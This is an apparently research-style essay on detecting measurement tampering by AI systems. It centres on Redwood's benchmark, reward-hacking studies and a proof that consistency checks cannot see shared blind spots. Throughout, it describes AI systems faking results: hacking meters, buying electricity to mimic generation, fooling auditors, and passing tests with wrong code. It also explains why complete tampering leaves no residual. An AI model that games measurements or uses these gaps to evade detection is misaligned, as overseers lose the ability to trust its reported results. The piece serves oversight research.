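# Why consistency-based tampering detectors miss blind spots shared by all measurements

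## Measurements, tampering and gaps in coverage

Measurement tampering detection is the AI safety problem of detecting when an AI system makes its results look good without achieving them. It arises when overseers cannot inspect the results directly and have to rely on meters, tests or cameras. Several proposed detectors look for disagreement between measurements. If two cameras watch the same room and someone hacks only one of them, their pictures stop matching, which is evidence of interference even if nobody knows what happened in the room. This approach is attractive because the overseer needs little beyond several measurements of the same thing, but it has difficulty with failures in which every instrument works and every reading agrees.

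The *outcome* is the fact in the world that the overseer cares about, such as the electricity actually generated. A *measurement*, also called a sensor, is a reading or test result used as evidence of the outcome.

### Why developers train on measurements

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which each attempt gets a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In a few domains the reward can be the outcome itself. A program that plays Go either wins or loses, and a formal proof either passes the proof checker or fails. In most domains developers have to reward a measurement that stands in for the outcome. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of a website whose owner wants satisfied users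 and measures the time they spend on the site. The two usually go together, so the measurement is useful, but the reward depends only on the time.

An everyday example is a programmer who wants a function to behave correctly on every input it will receive. No algorithm can determine this for every possible program (a consequence of Rice's theorem, 1953), and in practice nobody tries every input. Developers instead write unit tests, which are short programs that run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected answer.

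Tests are also easy to produce in bulk, which matters when a training run needs a huge number of tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that produces them for training the Qwen language models. The pipeline takes a bug fix that programmers have merged into a public project, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its broken state. The tests qualify if they fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The model then has to repair the project and is rewarded if the tests pass.

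That procedure confirms that the tests distinguish one particular bug from one particular fix, but not that they cover what the person requesting the fix wanted. The same team found tests that checked behaviour unrelated to the task description, and others that treated a typographical error as the expected output. They conclude that unit tests cover only a small part of human intent. Expert reviewers can judge more of it, but nobody can hire enough of them to score a training run.

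Roger and colleagues give a toy example of this gap. The task is to write a function that returns the sum of its two arguments. One test checks that 1 and 1 give 2, and the other checks that 2 and 2 give 4. The submitted function ignores its second argument and doubles the first, so it passes both tests. Given 1 and 3, it would return 2 instead of 4. Both tests work correctly, but neither covers that input.

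### The power plant

An appendix to the same paper gives a useful example, in which AI systems operate a power plant. It describes the most troubling failures there as concrete and short-term, such as the plant not generating electricity. The AI could be "merely buying and selling electricity instead of actually producing it", or it could be hacking the meters. The paper lists both in one parenthesis as instances of the same kind of trouble, but the difference between them matters a great deal for a detector.

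Suppose the plant should generate 500 megawatt-hours in a day, and several meters on its output line record the energy it sends to the grid. The overseer sees only the meter readings. At the end of the day, every meter reads 500. At least three different sequences of events could have led to these readings.

On one day, the plant burned fuel and generated 500 megawatt-hours. On another, it generated nothing, and the AI rewrote the meters' software so that they displayed 500 regardless of how much energy went down the output line. This is *tampering*, which means interfering with a measurement so that it no longer reports what its makers built it to report. On the third day, the plant again generated nothing, but the AI bought 500 megawatt-hours from other producers, brought them in through a second connection, and sent them out along the output line. The meters correctly counted the energy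 that passed them.

The exploit on the third day relies on a *shared blind spot*, a difference in the outcome that no measurement in the set responds to, even when all of them work as designed. Here the difference is between electricity that the plant generated and electricity that it passed on. If only one meter had this gap, another instrument might cover it.

Roger and colleagues call the good day a *real positive*, a case where every measurement looks good and the outcome occurred. They call both bad days *fake positives*, cases where every measurement looks good but the outcome did not occur. They avoid "true positive" and "false positive" because those terms describe whether a classifier was right, and no classifier is involved yet. The day with the hacked meters is a fake positive whether or not anybody ever examines it. The term covers both tampering and shared blind spots, which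 makes it convenient for scoring a detector but a little misleading for understanding one.

### Telling the two failures apart

The second and third days differ because the hacked meters no longer report what their makers built them to report, while the meters on the day of the purchase still do.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, put a version of this test into symbols. Write $S_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$ and $O_t$ for the observation from which the reward is computed. The two are linked by

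$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ describes how the state turns into an observation. Some variation in $\Theta_t$ is harmless: when a robot turns its head, its camera shows something else, and nobody minds. Tampering with the observation means pushing $\Theta_t$ outside the range that the designers intended. An agent can also leave $\Theta_t$ alone and steer the world into a state $S_t$ that earns a high reward it does not deserve. That is gaming without tampering. Hacking a meter changes $\Theta_t$. Buying electricity, at least on the most natural reading, changes only $S_t$.

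Work on coding agents makes much the same division. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses "tampering" only for an agent that modifies the evaluation's code or state and so changes what is being measured. Exploiting a weak proxy and fitting answers to the visible checks each have their own category. All three have occurred in real systems. The last kind can be hard to catch even with extra tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports three cases where a coding agent's shortcut passed both the visible tests and a hidden set, because the tests were poorly spread over the possible inputs.

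Other researchers classify these cases differently, and terms vary between papers. The Qwen Team divides bad passes by whether the tests covered too little or the agent actively looked for a way around the task, for instance by finding the original fix on the internet. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, separates systems that satisfy the letter of a reward from systems that break the intended limits of their environment, and describes its categories as somewhat overlapping. Both divisions are sensible for their purposes, but neither is based on the condition of the measuring instrument. For example, the meters are left in the same state whether an AI buys electricity as a deliberate deception or stumbles on the trick by trial and error.

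### Where the line blurs

The plant is a clear example, but some fake positives are hard to classify as either tampering or a gap in coverage, as a second example from the Redwood paper shows.

The problem of measurement tampering comes from a thought experiment by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what happens when people choose plans by how the predicted results look on camera. They noted that some plans would tamper with the cameras and, more generally, that some futures would look fine on camera but be terrible. A later ARC post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, uses the example of a diamond in a vault. The diamond may appear safe because it is safe, because someone tampered with the cameras, or because someone took it and left a fake.

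Roger and colleagues turned the vault into short computer programs. In each program, the vault is a list of objects that initially contains a diamond. A piece of code called the "protector" acts on the list, followed by another called the "robber". Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness of any object, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". The diamond counts as safe if it is still in the list at the end.

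In one of the paper's fake positives, the protector's code puts a rock as hard as a diamond in the vault, replaces the shine measurement with a function that always returns the diamond's value, and replaces the printed description with fixed text that mentions a diamond. The robber's code then removes the real diamond. All three measurements come out positive, but two are false because the code overwrote them. The code doesn't change the hardness measurement, which correctly returns the hardness of the hardest object in the vault, now the rock. The paper nevertheless describes the rock as tampering with the hardness measurement, and the whole case as measurement tampering.

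By the test above, the rock exploits a gap in the hardness reading. The other two readings don't share this gap because they respond to different properties, so the program had to overwrite them to make all three look right. This fake positive therefore involves both tampering and exploiting a gap, which a single label for the case hides.

Everitt and colleagues face the same problem with a camera. If an agent holds a picture in front of the lens, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Intuitively this is still tampering, so they define the relation between world and observation by the features that matter for the task, rather than by the full state of the world. The picture then counts as tampering because it breaks the link between the camera image and those features. But a slight extension of this reasoning makes bought electricity look like tampering too, if we assume the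 meters are meant to track generation.

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "built to report". The manufacturer built the meter to report energy passing through a conductor, but the plant's owner installed it to learn how much the plant generates. Roger and colleagues notice a similar ambiguity in how developers write down a reward. An AI that fakes the appearance of a diamond in the vault has gamed the rule if the rule rewards the appearance, but has corrupted the rule's inputs if the rule rewards an actual diamond. They define measurement tampering by purpose instead, as an AI deliberately making several measurements give the appearance of success, where the measurements are good enough that they would not all fail by chance. This is reasonable for an overseer who only wants to know whether the diamond is there, because to them a rock is as bad as a rewritten function.

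The manufacturer's description is better for thinking about detectors, mainly because one can check it by examining the instrument. A tester can send a known quantity of energy past the meter and see whether it counts correctly. The hacked meter fails this test, while the meter on the day of the purchase passes. The hardness measurement also passes when tested with an object of known hardness in the vault. The picture in front of the lens is a borderline case, because the camera fails if tested with the picture in place but passes if the tester removes it first. A few such cases do no harm, since bought electricity is not one of them.

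### What a detector has to work with

A *consistency check* is a detector that raises an alarm when measurements disagree with each other or with a model's predictions. In the simplest version, the overseer compares readings, such as those from two cameras on one vault or several meters on one line. In a more elaborate version, a model learns to predict the measurements, and the detector raises an alarm when a reading is far from the prediction.

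A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. Its task is to detect a single fact, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Researchers hope that a model has to work out what happened to the diamond to predict the measurements well, including faked ones. A probe could then find the answer inside the model even when the measurements are misleading. Redwood's benchmark tests several such probes alongside simpler methods.

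The benchmark is motivated by a wider hope that overseers could build measurements that are clearly reliable as long as nobody tampers with them. Training the AI not to tamper would then be enough to make its measured results trustworthy. The power plant does not meet that condition if it has meters only on the output line. On the day of the purchase, nobody has touched the meters, yet their readings mislead the overseer about how much electricity the plant generated. It remains an open question whether a consistency check can find anything wrong when every meter works and all of them agree, and if it can't, what other evidence could distinguish electricity the plant generated from electricity it bought.

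## How detectors use disagreement between measurements

Redwood's 2023 benchmark is still the fullest account of how such detectors work. Roger and colleagues tested two simple baselines and five more elaborate techniques on four datasets, using language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Given a case where all the measurements look good, each technique estimates whether the outcome really occurred, without learning from labelled examples of fakes.

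### Two hopes

Roger and colleagues give two reasons why this might be possible. Both draw on ARC's work, and they call their own optimism speculative.

The first hope is that failed tampering leaves evidence. An AI that tries to rewrite the software of four meters will sometimes rewrite only three, so the fourth reads zero while the others read 500. When honest work fails, the meters still agree. For example, a plant that burns too little fuel sends less energy down the line, and every meter records the shortfall. If a strategy tends to produce contradictory readings when it fails, that counts against the strategy even when it succeeds and the readings agree.

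Comparing the meters doesn't reveal tampering when the AI is buying electricity. If the AI wants 500 megawatt-hours and finds sellers for only 300, all four meters read 300, just as they would after a bad day without tampering.

Roger and colleagues themselves raise two concerns about this hope. First, some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. Second, the AI may not be the only one interfering. Suppose outsiders attack the meters and the AI stops them. The readings could have contradicted each other, as they can when an attack succeeds, but the plant generated everything it should have.

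The second hope is that faked agreement has a different cause from real agreement. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a model that predicts sensor readings. Normally the model predicts coherent readings because it predicts a coherent world behind them. If someone tampers with the sensors to show a convincing fiction, the model predicts coherent readings because the fiction was designed to be coherent. The predictions look alike, but different computations may have produced them. Later results for this approach are mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors that used models' internal features to flag cases that differed from the training environment. The detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

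Neither hope applies to a single yes-or-no reading, because there is nothing to compare it with. A single camera can be enough, because the parts of a video have to be consistent with each other. Roger and colleagues think this extra structure makes tampering easier to detect than other facts that an AI knows and its overseers don't. A follow-up post by the same group, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, rates tampering detection as more likely to work than training strong models on labels from weak ones in general.

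### What the benchmark provides

Both hopes are about causes in the world, which nobody can fully inspect. So researchers using the benchmark look for traces of these causes inside a *measurement predictor*, a model they train to predict the measurements.

Each dataset consists of texts, each with several yes-or-no measurements and one true answer. The *trusted set* contains easy cases, where overseers know that the measurements match the outcome. The *untrusted set* contains harder cases, where overseers don't know whether they match. At the power plant, the trusted days might be the early ones, when the AI copied procedures the engineers had shown it. The untrusted days would come later, after reinforcement learning has changed its behaviour and nobody can follow what it is doing.

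Roger and colleagues built the data, so they know the true answers for the untrusted cases too. They used those answers to score the detectors and to choose which techniques to present in the main text, but not to train the detectors. Choosing techniques this way may make the results look slightly better than they are.

The score is the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random real positive above a random fake one:

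$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{real}}) > s(x_{\text{fake}})\big),$$

where $s(x)$ is the detector's score for case $x$. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Anything well below 0.5 means that the detector has found a real difference but reads it backwards. For comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained a probe on the true answers, and they treat its score as a realistic ceiling.

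### Probing for evidence of tampering

The technique that did best overall builds on the first hope. It starts with the measurement predictor, in which a pretrained language model reads a text, such as a log of everything the AI did at the plant that day. Probes on the model's activations predict each measurement, and another probe at the end of the text predicts whether all of them will be positive. The researchers train the model and probes together on trusted and untrusted cases. The text doesn't include the measurements, so the model has to infer them from the events described.

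Next, the researchers freeze the model. From the data, they keep only the trusted cases, where they know that nobody tampered, and the untrusted cases where the measurements disagree, which they take as a sign of something like tampering. In the vault dataset, this leaves 5,000 trusted cases and about 3,000 with disagreement. They leave out the 10,000 untrusted cases where every measurement is positive, even though these are the cases the detector is for. A fifth of them are fakes, and an overseer would not know which.

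They then train a new probe to separate the two groups they kept. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations at the end of text $x$, the probe computes

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ comes out near 1 for trusted cases and near 0 for cases with disagreement. Finally, the researchers apply the probe to the untrusted cases where every measurement is positive. A low $p$ suggests a fake.

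In the final step, the probe has to generalise. All the tampering in its training data failed on at least one measurement, and the probe now has to recognise tampering that succeeded on all of them. This works if the model's activations encode tampering the same way whether or not it succeeds.

The two training groups also differ in difficulty, but this probably does little harm because the probe later has to classify only cases from the hard set. A more serious difference is that the readings agree in one group and disagree in the other. A probe that only predicted whether the readings would disagree would do perfectly in training but be useless on fake positives, where the readings agree.

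Roger and colleagues produced this failure on purpose by making a variant of one dataset in which each text states whether the measurements will be inconsistent and whether there will be evidence of tampering. The probe stopped working, and they concluded that it had probably learned to detect whether an overseer would find evidence instead of whether anyone had tampered. When they trained a whole model from scratch on the same two groups, some versions scored between 0.9 and 0.95. Their explanation is that training a model to predict measurements makes the visibility of evidence unusually prominent in its activations. Real plans would rarely state such things so plainly, but an AI that reasons about whether its overseer will notice something could cause the same problem.

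The choice of training cases also matters. Adding the untrusted cases where every measurement is negative made little difference on the vault but did not work on the dataset of stories. Adding the cases where every measurement is positive, labelled as free of tampering, failed in practice, which is unsurprising because some of those labels are wrong.

### Exclusion fine-tuning and the other techniques

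Exclusion fine-tuning builds on the second hope. It also starts from the measurement predictor but continues to train the whole model. It still trains the probes for individual measurements on every case, but trains the probe for "all measurements positive" only on trusted cases and on untrusted cases where at least one measurement is negative.

In the vault, this means that the diamond is really there in every positive example used to train the combined probe. None of the training examples has a hard rock, a rewritten shine function and a fixed description that together produce three positive readings. If the model computes "the diamond is there" as an intermediate step, the combined probe may come to depend on that step alone. On a fake positive, the individual probes would then predict three positive readings, while the combined probe would give a low score.

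The technique scored 0.89 on the vault, but probably for another reason, since it scored 0.90 when Roger and colleagues left the untrusted all-positive cases out of this training altogether. The individual predictions on those cases had therefore not improved the score. Roger and colleagues also describe how a model could defeat the method by working out each measurement separately, tampering included, and only then combining the results. The benchmark therefore gives the second hope little support, even where the technique designed for it scored well.

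Two further techniques make weaker assumptions about how tampering works. The "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fakes look stranger than genuine successes. Probing after concept erasure first removes the direction in the activations that encodes "all measurements positive", which real and fake positives share. It then trains a probe on the trusted set. The fifth technique trains a new probe on the trusted set without the erasure.

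The two baselines are even simpler. One trains a new model on the trusted set and relies on it generalising correctly. The other uses the measurement predictor's confidence that every measurement will be positive, which may be lower for fakes if they are harder to predict.

### The vault and the stories

The vault programs are easy to produce in large numbers. Roger and colleagues wrote 105 templates for things a protector or robber might do, 29 of which never lead to tampering. The trusted programs use only those 29. The team made eight versions of the dataset, each leaving out a random quarter of the riskier templates.

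On the vault, with the smallest model, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and the dirtiness probe 0.91. Roger and colleagues also tried setting a practical threshold by fitting two bell curves to each probe's scores, aiming to let through 5% of the fakes. The two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

The paper is inconsistent about how good these results are. Its section on the vault describes four techniques as beating the baselines but not coming close to the ceiling. A summary table lists the same four as coming close, and the discussion describes them as "almost matching" it. The ceiling can't exceed 1, so the evidence probe, at 0.93, is at most 0.07 below it. Whether that is close depends on the use. The probe ranks a fake above a real positive in 7 of every 100 pairs. If a probe trained on the true answers did so in only 1 of every 100, it would make a seventh as many errors.

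The vault scores also call for caution because they leave out half of the generated programs. In these programs, the diamond is safe and every measurement is positive, but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. Roger and colleagues excluded them because they reason that a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering would both discourage tampering, so the two need not agree on such cases. That is sensible, but the scores don't cover vaults where someone tampered unnecessarily.

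In another experiment, replacing the programs' keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters barely changed the scores. The models apparently relied more on patterns in the generated data than on knowledge of code. A detector might do well on such data but find no such patterns in the logs of a real plant.

The second dataset consists of short stories written by the language model GPT-4. In each, an AI has to earn a certain profit by a deadline and describes its plan, and the story stops before the AI carries it out. The three measurements are GPT-4's judgements of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a phone call to the bank and in the transaction records. The true answer is GPT-4's judgement of whether the account would really contain the money. In one fake positive, the AI plans to build a copy of the bank's website, trick the auditor into using it, invent trading partners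 and answer their phones with synthetic voices.

The untrusted stories are deliberately confusing. In some, the AI earns its money through hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering, but the profit is real. In others, outside hackers try to make a successful AI look like a failure. Some techniques that relied on the trusted set scored well below 0.5 on these stories, so what they had learned from the simple stories tended to give the wrong answer here. Exclusion fine-tuning also did badly. The evidence probe did best, but still scored far below the almost perfect ceiling.

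Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran the evidence probe on these two datasets. They report that its score rose from 0.95 to 0.985 on the vault and from 0.86 to 0.961 on the stories. They suspect that random differences in training the measurement predictor caused the change, and they warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly. A rise of 0.10 on the stories is large for such a minor cause, so small differences between techniques in the 2023 results are weak evidence that one technique is better than another.

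Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, uses disagreement between two classifiers rather than between measurements. It trains both classifiers to fit the trusted cases and rewards them for confidently disagreeing on a small share of the untrusted ones, in the hope that one learns to predict the measurements and the other learns to predict the outcome. ACE came within 0.01 of the evidence probe on the vault and did clearly better than the simple baselines on the stories. They suggest that such a method could help against an AI skilled enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt, but admit that the two classifiers may disagree about something irrelevant.

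### Text properties

The third dataset is convoluted, as Roger and colleagues acknowledge, but it is a useful halfway case. Each input contains a passage of text and a list of conditions, such as "technical tone", each of which triggers a change to the passage if it holds. The last condition adds expressions of joy, some confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. A language model rewrites the passage accordingly, and GPT-4 then answers three separate questions about whether the result contains positive emotions, whether it contains predictions and whether it refers to a film. The outcome is whether the last condition held.

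In one fake positive, it did not hold. But the passage's technical tone called for happy anticipation, its scientific language for a discussion of prediction markets, and its niche topic for a reference to an action film, and all three answers are yes.

The paper calls this tampering, but the measurements still work, in that the rewritten passage really does contain what GPT-4 reports. Each question is slightly too broad, which leaves a gap. The gaps are separate, and producing a fake positive requires exploiting all three. When a passage triggers only one or two of the substitutes, the answers disagree. Working measurements can therefore disagree, provided that each one has to be satisfied in its own way.

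The evidence probe and the dirtiness probe both beat chance and the simple baselines here, but fell well short of the ceiling.

### Wrong code that passes every test

The fourth dataset, function correctness, is the most similar to the purchase of electricity. Each input contains a programming problem, five to ten tests, and a function that may or may not solve the problem. The measurements are the test results, and the outcome is whether the function is correct. A fake positive is a wrong function that passes every test because no test covers the case it gets wrong, like the function that doubles its first argument.

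Roger and colleagues took about 11,000 problems from two existing collections and had an AI write another 38,000. They also had a model write faulty functions that would fail only some tests, for instance by mishandling an unusual input. The trusted set contains only functions of at most four lines and excludes wrong functions that pass some tests. Among the untrusted functions, 40% are correct, 5% are wrong but pass every test, and 45% pass only some.

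None of the techniques improved meaningfully on the simple baselines, and exclusion fine-tuning and the probes did worse than the baselines. This result is the benchmark's most direct evidence on shared blind spots, but it has several possible explanations.

Roger and colleagues mainly blame the models' poor predictions of both the test results and the correctness of the functions. If a model can't predict what will happen, a probe can extract little information from it. The table compares the four datasets, and its first two columns of figures show how well the models predicted measurements on the untrusted set, again as AUROC.

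| Dataset | One measurement | All positive | Do failed fakes leave strong evidence? | Evidence probe against simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | 0.93 | Yes | Much better |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | 0.91 | Yes | Better |
| Text properties | 0.84 | 0.75 | No | Better |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | 0.80 | No | Worse |

An appendix gives different figures for function correctness, 0.82 for individual tests and 0.73 for all of them together. Prediction was clearly worse than for the vault on either set of figures, so the explanation is plausible, but it may not be sufficient. Prediction was about as poor for text properties, and the evidence probe still helped there. The paper also reports that the probe trained on true answers did much better on function correctness than the simple baselines, so the activations contained some information about correctness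 that the techniques failed to extract.

A second explanation is that disagreement between measurements is weaker evidence of tampering here than in the vault. When one vault measurement contradicts another, somebody has almost certainly interfered, whereas a function that passes four tests and fails a fifth usually just has a bug. Roger and colleagues list the lack of strong evidence from failed tampering attempts as a limitation of both text properties and function correctness. That alone needn't prevent detection. Partly failing functions and fake positives are both wrong code, so a probe that learned to recognise wrong code from partly failing functions could in principle find fake positives too.

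But the model may never compute whether the code is wrong. It can predict a test result by following only the lines that the test runs, and Roger and colleagues suggest that a predictor might work this way. If so, its activations need not reflect an error on an input that no test uses. In the vault example, by contrast, it is hard to predict the honest measurements without working out where the diamond is.

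The evidence probe may also have learned to rely on function length because of how the researchers divided the data. Trusted functions have at most four lines, so every function with conflicting test results is longer than that. A probe could separate the two groups quite well by length alone, but length would be of little use later, when the probe has to distinguish correct longer functions from incorrect ones. Roger and colleagues do not report checking for this.

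Finally, fake positives arise more easily in this dataset than in the others. A fake positive needs three substitutes in the text properties data and three separate deceptions in the vault example. Here, one mistake is enough if no test covers it, because the function still passes every test. The tests don't disagree, so a consistency check finds nothing, and detection depends on what the model represents internally.

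Repeating the experiment with a model that predicts test results well would help to separate these explanations. If the probes then worked, the poor predictions in 2023 caused the earlier failure. If they still failed, the gap in the tests would be the more likely cause. The rerun by Daniels and colleagues does not settle this because it covered only the vault and the stories, where detection already worked best.

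### The assumption about measurements

Roger and colleagues say they don't know whether the failures on the last two datasets reflect real weaknesses in the techniques or unrealistic data. It is hard to tell partly because function correctness doesn't fit their own definition of the problem, which requires measurements so reliable that they wouldn't all be wrong by chance. Five to ten tests don't meet that requirement, because a programmer who isn't trying to deceive anyone can write an incorrect function that passes them all.

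Their plan to make measurements trustworthy by training the AI not to tamper depends on the same condition. It requires redundant measurements of every consequence that matters for judging the AI's actions, which assumes that somebody has already found and closed the shared blind spots without the detector's help. The power plant's overseer, for example, must already have thought of purchased electricity and installed something that responds to it.

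The paper acknowledges some limits of the plan. It covers only concrete outcomes that humans can recognise and that show up soon, probably within about a week. Good measurements may also be difficult or expensive to build. The paper's example of a task beyond the plan's reach is AI safety research. If people can recognise a finished solution but can't judge the steps towards it, even a perfect tampering detector won't reveal that an AI is avoiding useful work.

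Within these limits, Roger and colleagues expect that knowing the easily measured, concrete, short-term outcomes would prevent most oversight failures on many tasks, as long as a single mistake isn't catastrophic. That seems reasonable for a diamond in a vault, where a few different instruments cover most of what could go wrong. It is much less convincing for software, where the possible inputs vastly outnumber any set of tests. Yet they describe function correctness, their software dataset, as the only one of their four datasets close to a problem that developers were likely to face in the near future.

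## Why a shared gap produces no disagreement

A stronger model or cleaner data might have improved the poor results on function correctness. But a detector whose only input is the readings cannot distinguish two situations that produce the same readings, however good it is, because its input is the same in both.

### The same readings, the same alarms

Let $m$ stand for the full list of readings on one day. Meters have small random errors, so the state of the world determines only how probable each list is. Write $P_{\text{good}}$ for these probabilities on a day when the plant generated all its electricity, and $P_{\text{bad}}$ for a day when it bought some. A detector is any rule $D$ that turns a list of readings into an alarm ($D = 1$) or silence ($D = 0$). Its two rates are

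$$\text{false alarm rate} = \sum_m P_{\text{good}}(m)\,\Pr[D(m)=1],$$

$$\text{detection rate} = \sum_m P_{\text{bad}}(m)\,\Pr[D(m)=1].$$

If $P_{\text{good}}$ and $P_{\text{bad}}$ are the same, the two sums are equal term by term. A detector that raises a false alarm on 2% of honest days will then catch 2% of the purchases. A device that ignored the meters and sounded on a random 2% of days would do as well. Making the detector more sensitive raises both rates equally, so its AUROC is 0.5.

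The proof doesn't depend on how $D$ works. The detector could be a neural network, or it could average the readings, discard outliers or flip coins. *STAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, proves a similar result for a single reward score. The same scores could come from a world where every answer is clean or from one where every answer has an inflated score. Clipping the scores or taking medians doesn't help, because the result is still a function of the same scores.

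Exact equality is an idealisation, but the result degrades gracefully. The standard measure of how far apart two distributions are is the total variation distance $\delta$, which is half the sum of $|P_{\text{good}}(m) - P_{\text{bad}}(m)|$ over all possible readings. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves that the smallest possible sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate is $1 - \delta$. Since the detection rate is 1 minus the miss rate,

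$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false alarm rate} + \delta.$$

Suppose that on days when the AI buys electricity, the energy on the output line averages 0.1 megawatt-hours less than on an honest day. If three meters have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt-hour, $\delta$ is about 0.07, and a detector with a 2% false alarm rate could catch at most 9% of such days. If the AI does this every day for a hundred days, $\delta$ for the whole record rises to about 0.61, and an overseer who knows what the average should be has a fair chance of noticing. But the AI could eliminate the shortfall by buying an extra 0.1 megawatt-hours a day, and $\delta$ would then stay at 0 however long the overseer waited.

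A detector that compares many days can also use patterns that no single day shows. Honest output might vary between 480 and 520 megawatt-hours, while an AI that buys whatever is missing delivers 500 every day. Each reading would be unremarkable, but together they would be suspiciously regular. The proof covers the whole record only if the purchases also reproduce the ordinary variation, which takes some care but no access to the meters.

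### What a residual can register

A consistency check uses only part of the information in the readings, and a simple linear model makes clear which part. Suppose that

$$m = Hx + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ lists the quantities that describe the state of the world and $\varepsilon$ is the random error. $H$ is a table with one row for each meter, and the numbers in a row are that meter's response to each quantity in $x$. The outcome is a weighted sum of the same quantities, $c \cdot x$.

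The check asks whether any single state could explain the readings. It finds the state $\hat{x}$ whose predicted readings $H\hat{x}$ come closest to $m$, and whatever remains is the *residual*:

$$r = m - H\hat{x}.$$

The range of $H$ consists of every list of readings that some state could produce without error. The residual $r$ is the part of $m$ that lies outside this range. The check raises an alarm if the sum of the squares of the numbers in $r$ exceeds a threshold.

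A shared blind spot corresponds to a change $v$ in the world for which $Hv = 0$ but $c \cdot v \neq 0$. The readings after the change are

$$H(x + v) + \varepsilon = Hx + \varepsilon.$$

The outcome has changed, but no reading has, so the residual can't change either. Such a $v$ exists exactly when the outcome is not a weighted sum of error-free readings. The overseer can therefore test coverage without any data from the AI, provided that $x$ includes every quantity that matters. An overseer who has never thought of purchases will leave them out of $x$ and conclude that the coverage is complete.

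Complete tampering works differently. Here the world stays as it is, and someone adds an alteration $a$ to the readings. If $a = Hd$ for some $d$, then

$$m + a = H(x + d) + \varepsilon.$$

Untampered meters would show these same readings if the state were $x + d$. That state therefore explains them, and the residual doesn't change. Roger and colleagues informally concede that if tampering succeeded entirely, "we'd see no trace of an issue."

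Engineers in satellite navigation worked out the theory of such faults because receivers rely on residuals for safety. A receiver estimates four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. Any further satellites let it check whether the measurements are consistent. Uwineza and Farrell (2023), in *RAIM and Failure Mode Slope*, split every fault in the measurements into a part inside the range of $H$ and a part perpendicular to it. The part inside the range shifts the estimated position without affecting the residual, while the perpendicular part affects only the residual.

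So the residual responds only to the perpendicular part of a fault, which is harmless. The check is useful in practice because most faults have both a harmful part and a perpendicular part that the check can detect. If a fault has no perpendicular part, no threshold will reveal it. Faults that affect many signals at once do occur in real receivers.

This theory covers altered readings but not blind spots. Uwineza and Farrell assume that $H$ has full column rank, which means that every change in the state changes at least one reading. The assumption is reasonable for a receiver with a good view of the sky, since moving the receiver changes its distance to some of the satellites, but the overseer of the power plant can't make it.

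### Three meters on the output line

For the plant, let $x = (g, b)$, where $g$ is the electricity generated and $b$ the electricity bought, both in megawatt-hours. Each of three output meters reads the sum, so

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = (1, 0).$$

All three meters should agree whatever the state, so the best prediction for each is the average of the three. The residual is each reading minus that average. The table shows four days and leaves out random errors. This time the plant generates a little on the bad days instead of nothing.

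| Day | Generated | Bought | Readings | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest generation | 500 | 0 | 500, 500, 500 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Purchase | 100 | 400 | 500, 500, 500 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hack of one meter | 100 | 0 | 500, 100, 100 | 267, −133, −133 |
| Hack of all three meters | 100 | 0 | 500, 500, 500 | 0, 0, 0 |

Switching from honest generation to the purchase is the change $v = (-400, 400)$. Every meter loses 400 and gains 400, so no reading changes ($Hv = 0$), but the outcome falls by 400.

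Suppose one meter is hacked, and the three meters on the same line read 500, 100 and 100. No combination of $g$ and $b$ would produce these readings if all three meters were working. The squares of the residual add up to about 107,000. If each meter's random error had a standard deviation of 1, this sum would average about 2 on days without tampering, so almost any threshold would detect the hack. Hacking two meters, for readings of 500, 500 and 100, gives the same sum. The check would still detect a problem, but a majority vote would favor the two hacked meters.

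When the AI hacks all three meters, the alteration is $(400, 400, 400)$. This equals $Hd$ with $d = (400, 0)$, so the readings are what the meters would show if the plant had generated 400 more than it did.

The purchase and the full hack look identical at the end of the day. In this model, unequal alterations leave a residual and a purchase of any size leaves none, which is the basis for hoping that failed tampering leaves evidence.

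### More meters of the same kind

Suppose the overseer installs four more meters on the output line, making seven. To stay hidden, the AI now has to alter seven meters instead of three. Hacking just one also produces a somewhat larger discrepancy, with squared residuals adding up to about 137,000. The average reading becomes a better estimate of the energy on the line, too. If each meter has an independent error of 1 megawatt-hour, the error of the average falls from about 0.58 to 0.38 megawatt-hours.

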